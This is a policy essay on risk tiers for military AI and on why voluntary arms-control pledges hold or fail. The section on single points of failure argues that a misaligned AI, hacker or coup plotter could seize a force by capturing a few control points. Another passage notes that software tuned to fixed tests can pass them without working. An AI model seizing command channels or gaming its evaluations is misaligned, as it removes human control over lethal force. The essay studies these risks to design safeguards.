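A state has an obvious reason to rate its own systems low, because a lower tier means less work and fewer questions. Other states might notice if it reported dozens of systems in the lower tiers and none in the high one, or if a strike contradicted a rating. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. A government that had put such a drone in the medium tier, on the grounds that a person approves each attack, would face questions about that rating.

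Reference cases help with well-known weapons. For other systems, auditors can re-rate a random sample. Suppose a ministry has 100 systems in the medium tier and 10 of them belong in the high tier. Auditors who pick 10 at random have a 67% chance of finding at least one wrong rating, and picking 20 raises the chance to 90%. This takes little work and is fairly effective when the auditors answer to a legislature, as the GAO does. It does very little in a state where the auditors answer to the general who bought the system, and in either case foreign governments would have to trust the result.

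Labelling a weapon "defensive" is a more specific way to get it a low rating. The American exemption is narrower than that word suggests, because a person must supervise the weapon and it may attack only equipment, usually to stop a sudden or massed attack. But the exemption still seems to cover Patriot batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, because it sets no conditions about other aircraft nearby. It also covers weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, so a state could send an armed uncrewed boat towards a rival's coast and let it fire automatically at craft that came out to meet it.

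The sign of this problem is that the protected object keeps moving towards the other side. Drafters can address most of it by limiting the exemption to protecting people in an area closed to other traffic. This is one of the more effective remedies because rivals can check the location of a ship or a battery.

"Decision support" is a harder label to police because it is usually accurate. The sign that it is misleading is the number of targets each reviewer approves per hour, but the system's owner holds those logs. The House Armed Services Committee wants Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change would close the gap inside the United States. Between states, the best available remedy is probably to ask each government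 for its minimum review time per target. A false answer would be hard to disprove, though an officer who later described the work could contradict it.

### Ratings that go out of date

A correct rating can also become wrong while the system is in service. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes people initiating actions today and future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes a Pentagon official as saying a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both accounts can be true for now, but if practice changes as the doctrine describes, a use in the medium tier will move into the high tier without anyone buying a new machine.

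Commanders may not notice a gradual change in which each reviewer gets a little quicker, but it would show up in the rejection rate. In the earlier example, 5% of the software's proposals were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those, so they should reject about 4% of all proposals. If they reject only 0.5%, either the software has become much better or people have stopped checking. Supervisors could find out which by adding known bad targets to the queue, blocked so that nobody can attack them, much as airport managers project images of fake weapons onto baggage screens. I expect this to work better than telling people to stay alert. The test still depends on a commander wanting to know, so the rating should also expire after a year unless the responsible office renews it.

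Directive 3000.09 requires new senior reviews when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, but a long series of small software updates may never trigger a review. If each update raised the rate of wrongful attacks by 3%, the rate after 20 updates would be 1.8 times the original (1.03²⁰), even though no single update looked important.

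The remedy is to compare each new version with the one that officials approved, not with the previous one. Pentagon software rules that took effect in September 2026 would help, because teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models and versions, and a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Repeating a fixed set of tests catches a weapon that has become worse at what the tests measure, but it misses new behaviour that nobody thought to test. A team that tunes its software to those tests will also eventually pass them because of the tuning, not because the weapon works as it should.

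General-purpose models are the hardest to assign to a tier, because the same model can summarise maintenance reports and rank targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, though its uses for such models included operational planning and cyber operations. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese state-owned company Norinco unveiled an autonomous combat vehicle in 2025 that runs on DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose model. AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves do not clearly fit any of the Pentagon's current categories, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

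The same model appearing in several tiers is a sign of this problem, though not of wrongdoing. Rating each use instead of the model solves it in principle, but a planner may still paste a targeting question into a tool that the ministry approved for office work, and nobody will have rated that use. Access controls can help, for example by keeping target data off the networks where the office tool runs. A new version of the model can also change every use at once. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the American defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. This would give the ratings a shared starting point, but it can't replace testing each use, and I think it is the weakest of the remedies here.

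Suppliers can also set their own limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. A hierarchy shouldn't rely on such refusals, since a government can pressure the supplier or buy from another.

### Waivers and empty agreement

Every duty is harder to uphold in wartime. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews for "urgent military need". The waiver sensibly leaves testing and legal review in place, but it has no time limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping waivers in the revised directive.

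The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals without calling it a waiver. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone systems. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days, and officials can grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of use. These rules are reasonable for a unit under drone attack, but they can also make an exception the normal procedure.

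A waiver that outlasts the emergency is a sign of abuse. States could agree that each waiver names the official responsible, expires after 90 days and never applies to the top tier. Since the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of every waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Notification and expiry dates should reduce careless waivers, but they will do little in a long war, when officials can renew a waiver every 90 days and legislators will hesitate to object.

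States may also agree on the names of the tiers but on little else. Romansky describes a "chasm" between the principles that states share and the standards that would put them into practice. An example from Tan shows how two governments could use the same tier names but classify the same weapon differently. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the swarm searches for them one by one. One government could say that its officers chose the target and put the swarm in the medium tier. A rival could say that the swarm is now choosing its own targets and put it in the high tier.

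If every state can endorse the hierarchy without changing anything it does, the agreement is probably empty. States can fix this by negotiating the duties and several hard cases like this one together with the tier names. This works well for the listed cases, but it is slow and will lose endorsements, because some governments willing to sign a list of tiers will refuse to sign the duties.

### Many modest systems under one command

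All of these remedies concern one system at a time. In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges of the research group Forethought argues that the worst danger may lie in how the systems connect. He starts from the premise that armies depend on obedience but leave some room for refusal. If a general gives a plainly illegal order, thousands of people have to carry it out, and some of them may question, delay or refuse it. Autonomous systems that obey perfectly remove that check. If a few control points direct most of the force, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI needs to capture only those.

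Rating systems one by one misses the risk of losing many weapons at once. Suppose one control system runs 1,000 armed drones, and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking it over each year. If the drones are instead split evenly among ten control systems, each with the same 1% chance, the expected number of captured drones is still 10 a year, and each drone still has a 1% chance of capture. But if the ten systems fail independently, the chance of losing all 1,000 at once drops from 1% to practically zero. Small incidents become more likely, because the chance that at least one of the ten systems is taken over is almost 10%. The split achieves very little if all ten run the same software with the same flaw.

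The American risk guide does have a method for linked systems. If one system has a score of 7 in a category and 30% influence over another, the second system's score rises by 2.1. That would add 2.1 points to each of the 1,000 drones' scores. The guide's sample limit for a whole category is 30, so every drone could still pass. The guide has no step for totaling the scores across the fleet.

The obvious remedy is to rate the command network as a system too, and to set its tier by how much force any one point in it can direct. Torges groups the safeguards used for nuclear weapons under three headings. Integrity of command means the force obeys only genuine orders, which cryptographic authentication can verify. Containment limits how much force one compromised point can reach. Soundness of command means checking the orders themselves, for example by requiring a second person to agree or by letting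 subordinates refuse illegal ones. Governments have good reasons to adopt integrity and containment, which protect the commander's control. Commanders often resist soundness because it limits them, and it usually requires their consent.

A hierarchy could therefore require containment with some hope of success, but other states would find compliance very hard to check. The issue is becoming practical. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work towards a single American command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A single command can run many separate networks, so it doesn't need a single control point. A state that is designing such a command now could still choose separate networks easily.

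### Whether tiers legitimise what they permit

Supporters of a ban object that a hierarchy makes the weapons it permits seem legitimate. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 gives them some evidence. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new text was meant to make fielding easier, and told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure gives project managers a "green light". If that is right, the vagueness of the 2012 version had restrained managers, because they avoided a review they did not know how to pass. The Senate committee's draft would similarly write the reviews into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

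Supporters of tiers reply that states which refuse a ban, as the United States does, will build these weapons with or without tiers, and that testing, logs and a named official are better than nothing. I find this mostly convincing for weapons that already exist, but less so for weapons a government is still hesitating over, because having an approved route may lead it to build them.

The reply also depends on the top tier forbidding something a government might otherwise want. A hierarchy that forbids only machines nobody plans to build improves its members' reputations without requiring them to give anything up, and the American directive forbids no weapons. Drafters can weaken the objection by stating that a rating is not evidence that a weapon is legal, and by setting a date to reconsider what belongs in the top tier. They can't remove it entirely, because following an agreed procedure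 makes it easier for an official to defend a bad weapon.

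## Keeping voluntary commitments alive

A government can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, so anyone drafting one needs some idea of why governments keep the ones they do. Three pledges between rival powers are old enough to judge. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow announced deep cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons without signing anything. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack foreign companies to help its own companies.

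### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and take nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, learned of this only hours before the speech and announced largely matching cuts on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended the Soviet commitments for Russia in January 1992.

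The United States and the Soviet Union each had their own reasons for the 1991 nuclear cuts. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) reports that a failed coup in Moscow that August had made American officials doubt Soviet control over the warheads. European allies were also resisting new ground-launched weapons, and some American commanders thought conventional arms could now replace nuclear weapons in many roles. Washington was ready to make most of the cuts alone. Moscow worried about warheads in republics that were breaking away, and *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter) describes an attempt by an Azerbaijani movement to seize some.

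Koch (2012) describes bomber crews taxiing their aircraft off the alert parking areas the morning after Bush's speech. By evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in over 30 years. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two sides together gave up at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved.

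Vague wording in the pledges caused trouble. Both sides promised to move some naval weapons to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the bases where ships and aircraft operated. The Russians took it to mean any store run by a particular department of the defence ministry, even one next to the ships.

The pledges also did not state how many weapons each side started with. Russia says it cut its tactical weapons by 75%, but estimates of the 1991 stockpile range from 12,000 to almost 21,700, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017). The remaining quarter could therefore be anywhere from 3,000 to about 5,400 warheads. The two governments exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but Russia's became less detailed until the exchange stopped. A later exchange of percentages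 ended in 1999 over the war in Kosovo.

In October 2004 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound, and called the pledges a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think it still finished the promised cuts two or three years later. In 2018 its foreign ministry called the same pledges "fully relevant". Russia's statements about the pledges changed with its relations with Washington, but the number of warheads kept falling, probably because it did not want to pay for weapons it had no use for.

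The American promise about ships is now in doubt. The Navy took its nuclear Tomahawk missiles ashore by mid-1992 and finished retiring them in 2013. Donald Trump's first administration proposed a successor in 2018, and Joe Biden's administration tried to cancel it. Congress kept funding it, and the law now requires the missile to be ready by September 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). In February 2025 Trump said there was no reason to build brand-new nuclear weapons, according to Defense One's *Trump’s new ‘battleship’ should not carry nukes* (2025). That December he announced 20 to 25 "battleships" to carry the new missile, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 01* reported.

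*Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (Trachtenberg, 2026) defends the missile partly by arguing that Russia was supposed to eliminate its ship-based tactical nuclear weapons and did not. Yeltsin had promised only to take them off ships and destroy a third. The paper also points to the nuclear-capable cruise missiles on Russian ships today. Those missiles can also carry conventional warheads, and in 2018 Sokov and Potter saw no reason to think they carried nuclear ones. But outside observers can't tell by looking at a ship whether it complies with Yeltsin's promise.

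### Aiming missiles at the ocean

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin pledged that their strategic missiles would have no targets by 30 May. They also pledged to stop operating their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The Federation of American Scientists explains that three of the four American missile types then held no targeting data, while the older Minuteman III was aimed at the open ocean. Crews could restore the old targets in seconds to minutes.

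Supporters of detargeting argued that a missile launched by accident would now do little harm. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, disputed this. He claimed that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting Pledge*, 1997).

The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), issued on 3 January, reaffirmed that the five main nuclear powers did not target their nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on heightened alert. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the five changed its targets. The pledge has outlasted most arms agreements between the United States and Russia, but its survival is poor evidence that either country keeps it.

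### The promise about commercial hacking

Obama and Xi made their pledge on 25 September 2015, after some American pressure on China. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking six American organisations, and Obama threatened countermeasures nine days before the pledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. The pledge covered theft of trade secrets for commercial gain but not ordinary spying.

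Hacking did fall, but mostly before the pledge. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed to be based in China, and its report *Red Line Drawn* dates the start of the decline to mid-2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* puts the number of attacks at just over 70 a month at the peak in September 2013 and 10 a month by the start of September 2015. Xi was then reorganising the army and punishing corruption, and officers who stole secrets on the side were an obvious target. The pledge may have kept hacking low afterwards, but it can't have caused the earlier fall.

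FireEye's evidence is limited because a security company sees mainly its own clients' networks. Thirteen of the groups were also still breaking into companies between late 2015 and mid-2016. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that Chinese hackers might simply have become harder to detect.

The promise had failed by late 2018. That December the US Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American and British officials accused China of breaking its word. The men charged in 2014 had been army officers, which suggests that the army had cut back and the intelligence ministry had carried on or taken over.

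### What made the promises hold

| | Nuclear cuts, 1991–92 | Missile targets, 1994 | Commercial hacking, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did each side gain from its own restraint? | yes, both | slightly | China did for a while |
| Could others see a breach? | partly | no | yes, eventually |
| Did domestic rules carry it? | yes, through orders, budgets and dismantling | yes, through crews' settings | apparently in the army only |
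| Outcome | deep cuts, with the naval part now eroding | unknown | kept for about two years |

The cuts depended mostly on governments wanting restraint for their own reasons, and the hacking pledge weakened when such reasons did. Being able to see breaches mattered less for the cuts than one might expect, but it matters more when a state is tempted to cheat.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier assumed that a breach comes to light within a year. If a breach instead stays hidden for *k* years, a state that cheats earns 5 in each of those years and 1 a year afterwards, while a state that keeps its word earns 3 every year. For a government that discounts each year's payoff by a factor of *δ*, keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*ᵏ, or *δ*ᵏ ≥ ½. With *δ* at 0.8, this condition is only just met if a breach stays hidden for three years (0.8³ = 0.51),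 and it fails at four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). Drafters can shorten the time a breach stays hidden, though they can't change how patient a government is.

One Lawfare article argues that in the hacking case, private companies like FireEye encouraged compliance by giving both governments evidence of it. Military AI has few such observers, and nobody outside a headquarters can see which software a planner consulted.

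The launch-only part of a nuclear exclusion resembles the targeting pledge, since most leaders want it anyway and outsiders can hardly check it. It should last, and published orders would make it more concrete. Notices of border incidents meet all three conditions fairly well. The state that sends one protects itself, the neighbour usually sees the accident anyway, and a duty office can handle the notices routinely. Restrictions on targeting software are the weakest, because armies buy it for speed and a breach may stay hidden for years.

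Voluntary limits on software are also easier to reverse than the nuclear cuts were. When Russia declared itself free of its pledges in 2004, it had already dismantled thousands of warheads, whereas an army that deletes a program can restore it from a backup within hours.

### The Political Declaration after Biden

The Political Declaration on military AI that Washington launched in 2023 had a good start. Endorsing governments undertook, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to make methods and data sources auditable by their own defence personnel. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, including, by the count of Grantland and colleagues, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and every EU member. (The final version left out the original's nuclear commitment.)

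Their officials met near Washington in March 2024 and set up three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to help lead them.

The new Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations. It did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text, for which endorsements fell sharply. Washington does not seem to have formally withdrawn from its own declaration, but it has shown little public interest in running it. The groups could in principle meet without the United States, but few governments will put much effort into an American project that Americans have stopped attending, and the declaration had no secretariat to convene meetings.

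Much of the declaration's content survives inside the United States because it largely repeated rules the Pentagon already had. Senior reviews of autonomous weapons, for example, continue under Directive 3000.09. This overlap makes the commitments more durable but weakens the claim that the declaration changed American behaviour. Rotating the host would help keep a new package alive. The REAIM summits have moved between three countries and continued through changes of government in the Netherlands and South Korea, though with fewer endorsers.

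### A limit written into one company's contract

Sometimes the guardrail is a supplier's terms of use. The Pentagon gave contracts to several developers of large language models in 2025, and Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the Pentagon moved to label the company a "supply chain risk" and remove Claude from military systems within six months.

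The Pentagon argued that law and its own directives already govern how it fights, that an elected government should make such decisions rather than a vendor, and that commanders can't plan around software whose maker might object during an operation. A spokesman said the department had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. It was willing to continue other military work.

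In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) writes that Pentagon officials treated human approval as an unacceptable delay. But Getto does not want companies to set the limits either, and asks Congress to require human approval of lethal force by law. This seems right for the long run, because companies can change their own terms and voters have no say in them.

The limit failed its first serious test as a restraint on the Pentagon. OpenAI struck a replacement deal the same day, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, and xAI's Grok model was also entering military use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the new agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force, in line with existing law and policy. A limit tied to existing policy lasts only as long as that policy does, and the White House ordered an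 update of Directive 3000.09 that June.

CIGI also reports that legal experts expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail in court. Even if Anthropic won completely, the ruling would only lift the penalty, since a judge is unlikely to make the Pentagon buy a product whose terms it rejects.

### A common standard for companies

If every supplier had the same limits, the Pentagon could not have replaced one with another. UNIDIR is working on something like this with the UN human rights office. It announced the project at the A Coruña summit and was still consulting defence firms, software developers and investors in October 2026. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes voluntary guidelines for design, data, testing and support after delivery, which governments could also use when buying military AI.

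The institute names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. Others have asked not to be named, and contributors make no commitments. This arrangement is a reasonable way to get candid advice, but a company that won't give its name has made no promise that a customer or journalist could hold it to.

UNIDIR may have more success with governments. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France fund its new centre on AI, peace and security, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. That gives Russia and China less reason to call the institute partisan.

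A shared standard is still weak against a determined buyer. Suppose four companies can supply a model and each has an 80% chance of keeping a limit under pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold out is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the buyer needs only one to give way. Each company has just watched what happened to Anthropic, so the chance is probably lower. A framework would work better if governments wrote its terms into their tenders, because every bidder would then face the same requirement, but that again depends on the government wanting the limit.

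### Does soft law grow into treaties?

Examination digests describe India's approach as relying on voluntary norms becoming law. The best precedent comes from nuclear power. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on when a state should warn others about a radiation release that might cross a border, and what it should tell them.

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted a binding convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October. Negotiators moved this quickly largely because the guidelines had already settled much of the content.

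The guidelines failed as a voluntary measure but served as a first draft of the binding duty to report. States accepted that duty only after a disaster that nobody could hide, and a government loses little by reporting a radioactive cloud that its neighbours will measure anyway. Even then, the duty did not cover nuclear weapons. States may choose whether to report accidents with those, and the five main nuclear powers said they would.

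Most voluntary schemes have not ended this way. Of the three pledges above and the five reporting schemes described earlier, only the UN arms register has a treaty covering nearly the same data, and that treaty took more than 20 years. Gorbachev offered in 1991 to negotiate a verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the United States was not ready and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Bush's second round of pledges led to START II, a treaty on long-range missiles that never entered into force. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often voluntary commitments become binding, but they give little support to the assumption that this happens without further effort.

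Binding commitments can also become voluntary, as New START's limits did. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and a week later Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would keep to the limits as long as Washington did, according to Isachenkov, in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

A drafter who wants a treaty should write the voluntary text so that negotiators could copy all of it into one. It needs defined terms, thresholds and a message format, because after an accident with an armed drone, governments may be willing to agree to a treaty for only a few months. If the text contained only general principles, negotiators would have to work out those details in that time.

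### Checking the package after two years

Endorsements are the easiest thing to count and say the least. These signs are harder to fake, and an outsider could observe each of them:

| Measure | Sign that it is working | Sign that it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear exclusion | two rival nuclear powers have each published a dated order that applies it to their own staff and names the office responsible | leaders repeat the sentence, and no order has appeared |
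| Information exchange | one rival has sent another a notice about a real incident before the press reported it, and received an answer | the press reports an incident and no notice went out |
| Risk hierarchy | a government has delayed, restricted or cancelled a named system because of its tier | nobody has placed any system in the high tier |

If no incident happens in two years, the second row will have no result. States should then test the channel with a drill and publish how long the reply took.

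Four questions apply to the whole package:

1. Has it survived a change of government in at least one large military power?
2. Has a country other than the founder called and paid for a meeting?
3. Do the orders cover intelligence agencies and contractors as well as the armed forces?
4. Has anyone independent compared a state's conduct with its promise and published the result?

The hacking pledge shows how this check could mislead. In September 2017 the pledge would have looked healthy, because it had survived a change of US president, the G20 had adopted the same norm, and a private company had published encouraging figures. Only the third question might have raised a doubt. Fifteen months later the Justice Department brought its charges. States should repeat the check at four years and ask whether each government's original reasons for restraint still apply.
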